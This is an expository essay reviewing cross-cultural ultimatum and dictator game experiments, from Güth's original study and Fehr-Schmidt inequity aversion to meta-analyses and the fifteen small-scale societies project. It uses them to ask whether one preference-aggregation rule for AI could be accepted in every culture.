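# Cross-cultural variation in ultimatum and bargaining behaviour, and whether one aggregation rule for AI could be accepted everywhere

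## What is the ultimatum game, and what can it measure?

An AI system that serves many people needs an aggregation rule, which turns their preferences into one decision. Those people also have to accept the rule, and it is unclear whether people in different cultures would accept the same one. Much of the evidence on which divisions people accept or refuse comes from the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment that economists devised in the late 1970s for other reasons.

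In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Researchers have run the game with students in industrialised countries and with foragers, herders and small farmers elsewhere, and results differ from place to place. Researchers disagree about what the differences mean, and some doubt that the game measures fairness at all.

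Werner Güth, a German economist, ran the first experiment with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and they published it in 1982. In earlier bargaining experiments, people usually sat face to face and talked freely, so physical attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the result. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), Güth recalls that he wanted to exclude such influences and start from the simplest bargaining model he could find. A workshop gave him 1,000 marks in 1977 to run the experiment.

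### The rules of three games

In the ultimatum game, the experimenter provisionally gives the proposer a sum of money, say 100. The proposer then offers the responder a share, say 30. The responder knows the size of the sum. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 70 and the responder gets 30. If the responder refuses, the experimenter takes back the whole 100. There is no counter-offer or second round. The players usually receive real cash, and neither learns who the other is.

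The dictator game is the same, except that the recipient cannot reject the division. A divider who gives 30 always keeps 70.

In the third-party punishment game, a third player, the onlooker, watches a dictator game and can pay to have the divider fined. In one version the divider starts with 100, the recipient with nothing and the onlooker with 50, and each unit the onlooker spends costs the divider three. If the divider gives 10 and the onlooker spends 10 on a fine, the divider ends with 60, the recipient with 10 and the onlooker with 40. The recipient gains nothing from the fine, and the onlooker lost nothing in the division, so the onlooker has no personal injury to avenge.

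### What players who care only about money would do

Economists have a precise prediction for how self-interested people play the ultimatum game. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, uses the term only for people who "do not care about the outcomes of others". The prediction comes from working backward from the responder's decision. If the proposer has 100 to divide, a self-interested responder accepts any offer of 1 or more, because rejecting it means getting nothing, and is indifferent to an offer of zero. A proposer who foresees this offers 1, or zero if he or she expects the responder to accept it.

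This reasoning uses a strict idea of equilibrium, called subgame perfection, in which each player's plan must be the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. In a Nash equilibrium, which is a looser idea, neither player can gain by changing plans alone. Every possible division is a Nash equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher point out. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below 40, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40, and the responder loses nothing by holding to the plan when the offer is 40. The same argument works for any other figure. Subgame perfection rules out the responder's plan because the threat behind it is empty. A responder who cared only about money, and who actually faced an offer of 39, would take it.

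The prediction for the other two games is that dictators give nothing, and that onlookers never pay to fine dividers, who know this and so also give nothing.

*‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that in typical student groups, the most common offer in the ultimatum game is almost always 50 per cent, the mean offer is between 40 and 45 per cent, and responders reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2025) puts the mean offer in Western samples somewhat lower, at 30 to 40 per cent, but reports the same rejection rate. In the dictator game, the most common gift is zero and the mean is usually 20 to 30 per cent, with more variation between experiments.

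The pattern was there in the first experiment, in which 21 proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven proposers offered half, and the mean offer was 37 per cent. When the players came back a week later, the mean had dropped to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders turned down five of the 21 offers. So a little experience moved offers towards the prediction, but they were still far from it. Henrich and colleagues report that the basic results hardly change even with as much as three months' income at stake, and that proposers, if anything, offer a little more.

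### A model of people who dislike unequal outcomes

The prediction needs two things to be true: responders care only about their own money, and proposers know it. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, kept the assumption that people calculate and gave up the assumption that all of them are selfish. In their model some people have inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that is strong enough to affect choices. If player i receives x_i and the other player receives x_j, then player i's satisfaction with the outcome, or utility, is

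U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second subtracts an amount, scaled by α (alpha), when the player has less than the other, and the third subtracts an amount, scaled by β (beta), when the player has more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 a person would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

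Now let a proposer offer a share s that is less than half. A responder who accepts gets s, the proposer keeps 1 − s, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Acceptance is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejection leaves both with zero, which is equal, so it is worth exactly 0. The responder accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0 the threshold is 0, as for a self-interested responder. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5/2, or 25 per cent. Such a person values an offer of 20 out of 100 at 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 and refuses it, but values an offer of 30 at 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 and accepts it. With α = 1 the threshold is about 33 per cent. As α increases further, the threshold rises more and more slowly and never reaches 50 per cent, however much the person dislikes being behind.

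Fehr and Schmidt then made up a population of four types to fit the ultimatum results, and tested whether the same population would behave as real people do in other games. They call this test "rather crude". The first three columns below give their assumptions. The last two are calculated from these, for a proposer who offers just enough for each type to accept.

| α | Share of people | Lowest offer they accept, out of 100 | Share of all responders who accept that offer | Proposer's average income from it |
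|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything above 0 | 30% | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 | 60% | 45 |
| 1 | 30% | 33 | 90% | 60 |
| 4 | 10% | 44 | 100% | 56 |

In this population, a proposer with no concern for fairness does best by offering a third of the sum. The model's main achievement with this game is to explain how selfish proposers come to make respectable offers when responders are not selfish. It doesn't always fit the data closely. It predicts that 70 per cent of this population would refuse an offer of 20, while real students refuse it about half the time.

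The model does worse on the dictator game. A divider who gives away one unit loses one unit and narrows the gap by two, so the model predicts an equal split if the divider's β is above 0.5 and no gift if it is below. But in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and three co-authors, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 60 per cent of dividers gave something between zero and half. Fehr and Schmidt say that replacing the straight-line penalty for being ahead with a curved one would allow such gifts. They used the straight line to keep the model simple.

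Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal when the players come from different cultures. One is that people judge other outcomes against an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt justify this for the laboratory, where players meet as equals and get their roles at random, but they say the reference point elsewhere is an empirical question. The reference point can shift even in the laboratory. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder, equal splits nearly vanished, and offers settled around a third of the total.

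The other assumption, that β stays below 1, implies that nobody rejects a hyper-fair offer (one of more than half), whatever the value of α. Güth and Kocher note that a small number of people do reject such offers.

### What an offer shows and what a rejection shows

A proposer who offers 40 may think that is the decent amount to give. The same proposer may also want to keep as much as possible and expect responders to reject lower offers more often. These motives can't be distinguished from the offer alone, and Güth and Kocher allow for both. If responders refuse 20 half the time, an offer of 20 earns the proposer 80 × 0.5 = 40 on average. An offer of 40, which Western responders almost always accept, earns nearly 60, and an offer of 50 earns 50. Economists call the offer with the highest average return, given how often responders in that group reject each offer, the income-maximising offer.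 In student groups it is around 40 per cent or an equal split, so a greedy proposer who understands the other players will make an offer that looks generous.

The dictator game helps to separate the motives, because the recipient cannot refuse. Dictators give 20 to 30 per cent on average, while proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40 to 45 per cent, which suggests that a large part of a typical offer comes from fear of refusal. This estimate is rough, because dictator results vary widely.

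Rejections are easier to interpret than offers, because the responder moves last and, in a single anonymous game, cannot be building a reputation with the other player. Someone who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 away from the proposer. Concern for the total payoff cannot explain this, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing. For this reason, Güth and Kocher consider rejections a more serious problem for the standard theory than equal offers.

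Rejections are also more useful than acceptances for learning which rules people could live with, because they show what people will refuse even when refusing costs them money. Formal rules of division, known as bargaining solutions, likewise start from what each party gets without an agreement, which in this game is nothing. Acceptance is only weak evidence of approval, because a responder who takes 30 may still think the offer unfair, and the game doesn't record that.

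A fixed principle alone doesn't explain rejections either. Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte (2026), in *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, reviewed 31 studies and found that refusals also vary with mood and anger, with how weak responders feel their position is, and with whether they have a better option elsewhere. A responder in a good mood is more likely to accept a low offer. We can therefore learn rather little from one person's refusal and more from the pattern across many people.

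### The strategy method

That pattern is hard to observe because proposers make so few low offers. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and under 4 per cent, or about thirty offers, were below 20 per cent. In a village where an anthropologist can recruit perhaps thirty pairs, there might be one such offer or none.

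Under the strategy method, responders say which of all possible offers they would accept before they see the actual one. With a sum of 100 and steps of 10, each responder answers eleven questions, for offers from 0 to 100. The experimenter then pays both players according to the responder's answer to the offer the proposer made, so the answers affect real payments. Researchers therefore learn how every responder would react to every possible offer, even offers that no proposer in that group makes. They can then work out how many people would refuse each offer, find the income-maximising offer, and check whether actual offers are higher. Offers well above the income-maximising one are hard to explain as good judgement of what responders will accept, though a proposer who is very afraid of refusal or guesses badly could still make them.

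A shorter version asks responders only for their minimum acceptable offer, the lowest they say they would accept. Güth and Kocher point out that this assumes people who accept one offer will accept every larger one. Someone who would accept anything from 30 to 60 but refuse 70 or more has to answer "30", so only the full schedule records refusals of hyper-fair offers.

This method may understate how often people would reject offers they had actually received. Anger is one cause of refusals, and a responder considering an imagined offer of 10 may be calmer than one who has just received it. Researchers have not settled whether this lowers rejection rates, so the rates are not strictly comparable when one team collects schedules and another records responses to actual offers.

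## How similarly do people in industrialised countries play it?

At the end of the 1990s, the usual view was that people in industrialised countries play the ultimatum game in much the same way. In a review of earlier experiments, the anthropologist Henrich (2000) listed average offers of 40 per cent or more in places as far apart as Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Los Angeles and Yogyakarta in Indonesia. Researchers had concluded that the degree of anonymity and the players' culture each had little or no effect. But the figures for Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo come from a study that looked for differences between countries and found some.

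### Four cities and one procedure

In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo* (1991), Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran the game with students in Israel, Yugoslavia, the United States and Japan. Each student played ten rounds, each with a different partner.

Comparing countries is hard because the experimenter, the language and the currency change along with the players. The experimenters who worked abroad also ran sessions in Pittsburgh, to help separate their own influence from differences between countries. To account for different currencies, players in every city divided 1,000 tokens, and the researchers set the value of a token so that the total would buy roughly ten dollars' worth of goods in each place. In some Pittsburgh sessions the total was thirty dollars, to test whether a misjudged exchange rate would matter.

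Language is harder to hold constant, so Roth and colleagues added a second game as a check. In this market game, nine players each make an offer to a tenth, who can accept or reject the best one. Economic theory predicts that competition will push the nine to offer almost everything, and they did in all four cities. If a clumsy translation or an unfamiliar experimenter had distorted behaviour, the market results should have differed too. Roth and colleagues concluded that language, currency and experimenter did not cause the differences they saw in the ultimatum game. The check is good, but it could miss some translation problems. Anyone who holds out for a fair price in the market game loses to a rival, so a misleading word about fairness might affect only the ultimatum game.

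By the tenth round of the ultimatum game, the most common offer was still half the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40 per cent in Jerusalem and between 40 and 45 per cent in Tokyo.

Offers were lower in Jerusalem and Tokyo than in the other two cities, but rejections were no more common, because responders there were more willing to accept any given low offer. If responders were the same everywhere, the lower offers should have brought more rejections. For example, if responders in every city refused an offer of 40 a quarter of the time and almost never refused 50, a city where proposers offered 40 would have many more refusals than one where they offered 50. Roth and colleagues concluded that the students differed in what they regarded as a reasonable offer, not in how aggressively they bargained, and that proposers and responders in the same city more or less agreed about what was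 reasonable.

Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted a simple model to the same data, in which a player's satisfaction is a weighted sum of their own money and the other player's, plus a term for uncertainty about payoffs. On average, responders in all four countries put a negative weight on what the proposer earned. If that weight is −0.25 and uncertainty is ignored, an offer of 20 out of 100 is worth 20 − 0.25 × 80 = 0, so the responder accepts anything above 20. If the weight is −0.5, the threshold rises to about 33. On this account, responders in the four cities have the same kind of motive but differ in its strength.

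### One city for each country

Roth and colleagues tentatively interpreted their results as cultural differences. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, object that nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. Roth and colleagues, like most researchers doing such studies, had only one city in each country, so they could not compare differences between countries with differences within them.

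Studies comparing Japan and the United States have conflicting results. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States. Buchan, Croson and Johnson (1999) found higher offers in Japan, where one group of eleven participants offered an average of 51 per cent of a 50-dollar sum. Both teams compared students in Tokyo with students in Pennsylvania, so the choice of city can't fully explain the disagreement. Okada and Riedl found no difference in offers or rejections between Vienna and Kyoto.

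One possible reason is that the groups of students differed in ways other than nationality. *Culture, Nationality and Demographics in Ultimatum Games* (Botelho, Hirsch and Rutström, 2000) found no significant effect of nationality in a simple ultimatum game run in Russia and the United States, though men and women behaved differently. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in both countries women offer 48 on average and men offer 40. If women make up three quarters of the players in one country and one quarter in the other, the average offers will be 46 and 42, and a researcher who doesn't record gender will report a four-point gap between nations.

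Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2001), in *Bargaining behavior, demographics and nationality*, then reanalysed the data from the four cities. They found that the size of the country effects depends on the method of analysis and the characteristics controlled for. Countries still differed in how players began and how they changed over the rounds, but the differences also depended on combinations of country, gender and ethnic background, and some subgroups came closer than others to the prediction for self-interested players. In the published version (2005), they call it "overly simplistic" to characterise cultural differences by a single trait such as nationality.

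### Seventy-five results from 25 countries

In a meta-analysis (final version published in 2004), Oosterbeek and colleagues statistically combined 75 results from 37 papers on the standard ultimatum game. They excluded games played for imaginary money, games between groups and games in which the players knew each other's names. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers.

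The table gives the 2003 averages for the richer countries in the collection and for Eastern Europe. "Results" means the number of separate results from each place.

| Place | Results | Average offer (%) | Offers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States | 22 | 41 | 17 |
| Western United States | 6 | 43 | 9 |
| Israel | 5 | 42 | 18 |
| Japan | 3 | 45 | 19 |
| France | 3 | 40 | 31 |
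| Slovakia | 3 | 43 | 13 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 42 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| Romania | 2 | 37 | 24 |
| Austria | 1 | 39 | 16 |
| Germany | 1 | 37 | 10 |
| Spain | 1 | 27 | 29 |
| Sweden | 1 | 35 | 18 |
| Yugoslavia | 1 | 44 | 27 |

Rejection rates vary much more than offers do. But these averages mix experiments with different stakes and methods, so Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The average offer fell only slightly as the sum grew, by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in the collection, measured against income per head. Players in their first or only round offered about three points more than experienced players. Whether the players were economics students made no significant difference.

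Studies that used the strategy method had rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher, even at the same average offer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if responders were calmer when considering imaginary offers. All of these studies asked only for a minimum acceptable offer, so the result may not hold when responders must answer for every possible offer. Still, if studies used the method in one country but not in another, a simple comparison could show a large national difference where there was none.

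After these adjustments, offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but rejection rates did. Compared with the eastern United States, the rejection rate was 13 points higher in Asia and 7 points lower in the western United States, while Western Europe was within one point.

The Asian result is statistically weaker than the difference between the two halves of the United States. Oosterbeek and colleagues had too few results to analyse countries separately, so "Asia" combines Japan with Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea. Before adjustment, responders rejected 5 per cent of offers in Mongolia and 34 per cent in Papua New Guinea. Japan's 19 per cent was close to the 17 per cent in the eastern United States. We can therefore learn little from the regional figure about whether Japanese students reject offers more readily than American ones.

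### Do national culture scores predict behaviour?

Calling a difference cultural doesn't explain it unless we can say which part of the culture produces it. Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to identify that part using country-level scores from other researchers.

Geert Hofstede scored national cultures using a survey of IBM employees in 50 countries and three regions. His individualism score measures how far people are expected to look after only themselves and their immediate families. His power distance score measures how far less powerful people expect and accept unequal power. Oosterbeek and colleagues predicted that proposers would offer less in more individualist countries and that responders would reject less often in countries with high power distance, but neither prediction held up.

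They also used political scientist Ronald Inglehart's scale, which rates countries from traditional to secular, and treated it as a measure of respect for authority. They expected more respect for authority to go with lower offers and fewer rejections. Rejections were not significantly related to the scale, but offers were about 1.6 points lower for each additional point of respect for authority. This amounts to a difference in offers of about five points between Japan, the lowest-scoring country studied, and Peru, the highest. National answers about trust and the value of competition did not predict offers or rejections, and neither did income per head or income inequality.

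The one significant result, for authority scores, is open to doubt. Oosterbeek and colleagues ran 14 tests, comparing seven national measures with both offers and rejections. If no measure had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level would still be about even. They had authority scores for only 13 of the 25 countries and filled in the average for the rest. Peru has the highest authority score and the lowest average offer, 26 per cent, but its only result comes from the Machiguenga, a people of the Amazon forest whom a national survey may describe badly.

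### Richer and poorer countries

In a later and larger meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021) combined 96 results from the ultimatum game with 144 from the dictator game. They tested what they call the fairness hypothesis, that offers in the two games should be equal if fairness is the only motive.

A 2017 conference version of the analysis, with the same numbers of results, estimates the average offer, in per cent, at the two ends of three scales of economic development. The first scale is an index that combines income per head, the United Nations' human development index and the poverty rate. The second is the share of people with a bank account, and the third is the World Bank's ranking of how easy it is to do business.

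| Measure of development | Ultimatum, least developed | Dictator, least developed | Ultimatum, most developed | Dictator, most developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, human development and poverty | 42 | 36 | 38 | 21 |
| Bank accounts | 42 | 39 | 39 | 24 |
| Ease of doing business | 40 | 38 | 40 | 23 |

Offers in the ultimatum game are almost the same in the most and least developed countries, but dictators give much less in the most developed. The gap between the two games is 15 to 18 points in the most developed countries. In the least developed it is 3 to 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This matches the published paper's conclusion that the less developed the country, the less reason there is to reject the fairness hypothesis.

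This suggests that similar ultimatum offers can come from different motives. On the first measure, almost half of the average offer in the most developed countries seems to be made to avoid rejection, compared with about a seventh in the least developed.

The conference version goes further and concludes that people from less developed countries "tend to be fair" and people from more developed countries tend to be unfair. It counts a dictator as fair if he or she gives at least the average local ultimatum offer. It takes that offer to reflect the local standard of fairness, on the assumption that proposers guess correctly what responders will accept. But proposers seem to offer a good deal more than they need to. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarised several meta-analyses and put the average offer at 41.5 per cent and the average minimum acceptable offer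 at 27.1 per cent. This definition of fairness still works if the extra margin is the same in every country, as the conference version acknowledges, but nobody has shown that it is.

A second problem is that in rich countries these games are mostly played by students in university laboratories, while in poor countries they are more often played in the field. Part of the apparent effect of wealth could therefore come from the laboratory setting. When the researchers allowed for this, they found that dictators in laboratories gave about 6 points less than those in the field, while proposers in the ultimatum game offered about 3 points more. The estimated effect of development on dictators' giving, using the first measure, fell by almost half but remained significant. Its effect on ultimatum offers was no longer significant.

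### What pooled studies cannot separate

Pooling many studies can show whether a result depends on one unusual team or group of students. In the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, the average offer was never below 26 per cent, so the self-interest prediction failed wherever the researchers went. Pooling also lets researchers estimate the effects of features that vary across experiments, such as the stakes.

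Meta-analysis works much less well for comparing countries. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis, 11 of the 25 countries had a single result, while the United States had 28. Spain's average offer of 27 per cent might reflect Spain, the particular city, the year or the way one team explained the game, and no statistical method can separate these causes using a single number. Researchers can also adjust only for what the original papers report. Oosterbeek and colleagues had no data on the mix of men and women, for example, which Botelho and colleagues thought important. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, classify meta-analyses mainly by the source of their data and consider how each kind bears on the study of cross-cultural differences.

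Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that Asian offers are about 3 points higher than those in the eastern United States, with a margin of error from roughly 1 point lower to 6 or 7 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a real gap of 5 points, which is as large as some of those between Roth's four cities.

Averages can also hide differences in how people share. If everyone in one city offers 40, while in another half the proposers offer 50 and half offer 30, both cities average 40, but responders in the second face many more low offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues wanted to include the spread of offers, but most papers did not report it.

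Roth and colleagues, by contrast, used a common procedure, which reduced the differences between teams, but they studied only one city in each country. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe an experiment that would address both problems by running the same game in several cities in each country. It would test whether countries differ from each other more than cities in the same country do.

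## What did the study of fifteen small-scale societies find?

By the mid-1990s almost everyone who had played the ultimatum game was a university student. Boyd and Henrich noted in *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, a proposal for a much larger study, that many economists had taken the similar results from different countries as a sign of an innate way of reasoning common to all humans. Henrich already had a result that did not fit this view, from running the game in 1996 with the Machiguenga, who live in the forests of south-eastern Peru.

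### One community in the Amazon

The Machiguenga hunt, fish, gather and grow manioc, a starchy root. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, report that each family can produce nearly everything it needs and rarely works with others. People buy salt, sugar and machetes, but the nearest towns are at least eight hours away and anonymous dealings are almost unknown.

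Henrich first gathered twelve young men and explained the game in simple Spanish from a written script. A bilingual schoolteacher then explained it again in Machiguenga and showed them the money. Each man went into Henrich's house alone, heard the rules a third time, and had to answer at least two practice questions correctly before making a real decision. Starting the next day, Henrich sought out other people at random and taught them the game in private. He left out several who still could not answer the practice questions after half an hour or more. The sum was 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people.

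The 21 Machiguenga proposers offered 26 per cent on average. The most common offer was 15 per cent and the next most common 25 per cent. Ten offers were 20 per cent or less, and responders refused one of them, the only refusal in the experiment. If the Machiguenga had refused such offers half the time, as students do, the chance of one refusal or none in ten would be about 1 per cent.

Henrich then ran the game with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeping conditions as similar as he could. He used the same script, translated into English, with the same examples and test questions. The sum was 160 dollars, which was also about 2.3 days' pay for a student with a part-time university job. He recruited only from the anthropology department because, like the Machiguenga community, it had about seventy adults. Players in both places averaged about 26 years old, and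 most knew Henrich. The 15 student proposers offered 48 per cent on average, and nobody refused.

Henrich and Smith acknowledge that anthropology students may care more about equality than most people, and the students' 48 per cent is a little above the usual American average. But the Pittsburgh students in the four-city study offered 45 per cent in their first round, still 19 points above the Machiguenga.

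In interviews after the game, several Machiguenga responders said they would always accept any money, whatever the proposer was getting. They seemed to think they had been unlucky to be the responder, and did not feel that the proposer was taking advantage of them. The students said they would refuse unfair offers, by which they usually meant less than 25 per cent. The few Machiguenga who offered half said that half was fair, and were sure that others in the community would have accepted less.

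### Twelve researchers and 564 pairs

The low offers Henrich found among the Machiguenga might have been an accident of how he ran the experiment. In November 1997, twelve field researchers (ten anthropologists, an economist and a psychologist) and several behavioural economists met for three days in Los Angeles to redesign the game for remote places where many people could not read. The field researchers chose some societies that resembled the Machiguenga, to see whether the low offers would turn up again, and others that differed widely in how people lived.

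The team ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. Three lived mainly by foraging, six by clearing and planting small forest gardens, four by herding and two by settled farming. Each pair played once, for the local equivalent of a day's wages or more, and neither player knew who the other was. In most places the researchers tested whether people understood the game and excluded those who did not. In total, 564 pairs played, from 10 pairs in each of two herding societies in Mongolia to 117 among the Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe. The team also ran dictator games in three of the societies.

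The table below gives the results for twelve societies from the 2005 paper by Henrich and colleagues. The paper's text puts average offers between 26 and 58 per cent, but its table has them between 25 and 57. The figures below are from the paper's table.

| Society | Pairs | Average offer (%) | Most common offer (%) | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57 | 50 | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |
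| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48 | 40 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 117 | 44 | 50 | 9 of 118 | 6 of 13 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44 | 50 | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43 | 30 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 14 | 43 | 50 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38 | 40 | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37 | 50, then 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
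| Mapuche, Chile | 31 | 34 | 50, then 33 | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33 | 20, then 50 | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26 | 15, then 25 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The other three societies, the Sangu of Tanzania and the Torguuds and Kazakhs of Mongolia, had average offers between 35 and 41 per cent. In the village of Lamalera, Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling. He also showed responders made-up offers, averaging 30 per cent, instead of the real ones. We therefore don't know how people in Lamalera would have responded to the generous offers their neighbours actually made.

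Some figures changed as the team worked on the data. The first report of the results, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), gave the Aché an average offer of 51 per cent, but the later figure is 48. It also reported that the Quichua refused 2 of 13 offers and the Achuar none of 16, whereas in the later table the Quichua refused none of 14 and the Achuar 2 of 15. Both versions have two refusals in 29 games, but they are listed under different peoples. John Patton, who ran these games, paired Quichua and Achuar players at random, so refusals could easily have been counted under the wrong group. With samples this small, moving two refusals can change whether a people appears to tolerate low offers.

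### Low offers that people accepted

The project found more societies like the Machiguenga. Among the Tsimane, forest gardeners in Bolivia, 47 per cent of offers were 30 per cent of the stake or less, and responders accepted every one. More than half of the offers to Quichua responders were also that low, and the responders accepted all of them.

Far fewer offers were low enough that a student would probably refuse them. The Tsimane had only five offers of 20 per cent or less and the Quichua three. If people refused such offers half the time, three acceptances in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The Quichua evidence alone is therefore thin, and the case for a real difference depends on combining several societies. For the six South American societies, the researchers' figures add up to 4 refusals in 35 offers of 20 per cent or less. In the remaining societies, leaving out Lamalera,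 responders refused 21 of 44, close to the student rate.

People who accepted low offers did not always think them fair. Henrich ran the game with the Mapuche, small farmers in southern Chile, who refused only 2 of 12 low offers. Henrich and Smith report that in interviews Mapuche responders called low offers unfair. Many thought for a long time and wanted to refuse, but they were unwilling to give up the money to punish the proposer. A Mapuche responder who accepted 15 per cent with a grievance would therefore look the same in the results table as a Machiguenga responder who accepted it without complaint.

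### The Hadza and the Aché

The Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, refused 13 of 55 offers, a higher rate than in most of the other societies. This was mainly because their proposers made so many low offers. They offered 20 per cent or less in 21 of the 55 games, whereas only one of the 27 first-round offers in Pittsburgh in the four-city study was that low. The Hadza refused 43 per cent of these low offers, which is not far from the rate among students.

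Henrich and colleagues connect this with how the Hadza share food. The Hadza share meat widely, but with complaints, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to bring meat in unseen. People share because they fear gossip and exclusion. On this reading, proposers were trying to avoid sharing and responders were punishing them for it, much as they would in camp.

The Aché of Paraguay also share meat. They foraged full-time until about three decades before the study and still go on long foraging trips. Their hunters often leave a kill outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, and give up their own share. Almost all Aché proposers offered 40 per cent or more, and nobody refused an offer. Both peoples share food extensively but behaved in opposite ways in the game, which the researchers attribute to their different reasons for sharing.

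The Aché result may partly reflect how Kim Hill explained the game, which was by comparing it to how the Aché divide the fat of hunted animals. Players might well have then divided the money as they divide meat.

### Refusing more than half

In two societies in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, many proposers offered more than half the sum, and responders refused these hyper-fair offers about as often as they refused offers below half. The Au refused 8 of 30 offers, although only one of the 30 was 20 per cent or less. The Gnau refused 10 of 25, and 7 of those 10 were above 20 per cent.

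Neither self-interest nor inequity aversion, as Fehr and Schmidt model it, can produce such refusals.

Henrich and colleagues attribute the refusals to gift-giving customs in these villages and across Melanesia. Someone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, takes on a strong obligation to repay it. The giver may ask for repayment at an awkward time, or in a form the receiver dislikes, such as support in a political alliance. Debts that people fail to repay add up and lower their standing. People therefore often refuse very large gifts, especially unrequested ones.

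No such debt could arise in the experiment, because the responder did not know who had made the offer and could never have to repay it. The explanation therefore works only if people who grew up with these customs still feel uneasy about large gifts when they have no reason to. That is plausible, since students who refuse 20 per cent from a stranger they will never meet again may be carrying over their anger in a similar way. But the researchers did not interview the Au and Gnau after the game, so the explanation is based on what anthropologists know about Melanesia and not on what the players said about their choices.

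The researchers also suggest that the Au and Gnau may be unusual in making such large offers, since people in many societies dislike excessive generosity. Their own results don't fit this well. About 16 per cent of Aché proposers offered more than half, and the Aché accepted all of these offers. Four Mapuche and many of the proposers in Lamalera also offered more than half. The four Mapuche said they feared someone might refuse half or less, so an offer of more than half can also come from caution.

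### Did proposers offer more than they had to?

A low offer earns the proposer the most where responders seldom refuse. The Machiguenga accepted nine of ten low offers. If an offer of 15 from a stake of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, the proposer earns 85 × 0.9 = 76.5 on average. An offer of 26 that responders always accept earns 74, and an offer of half earns 50.

Henrich and colleagues used refusals to estimate the income-maximising offer in eight groups, counting Sangu farmers and Sangu herders separately, and compared it with what proposers actually offered. They could not do this for the Tsimane, Quichua, Aché and Kazakhs, who refused no offers, though these groups would probably have accepted much lower ones. The calculation gives no sensible answer for the Au and Gnau, because larger offers were no less likely to be refused than smaller ones.

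The estimates depend on very few refusals, with one among the Machiguenga and two among the Orma, who are herders in Kenya. To see how much chance might have affected the results, the researchers used bootstrapping. From a group with 56 offers, for example, they drew 56 at random, allowing the same offer to be drawn more than once, then recalculated the average and the income-maximising offer. They did this 1,000 times. The average offer was above the income-maximising one in practically every round among the Achuar, the Shona, the Orma and the Sangu herders, and in more than 98 per cent of rounds among the Machiguenga and the Mapuche. The Hadza result was less certain, as the reverse was true in about a quarter of rounds. The Sangu farmers offered roughly what would have earned them the most.

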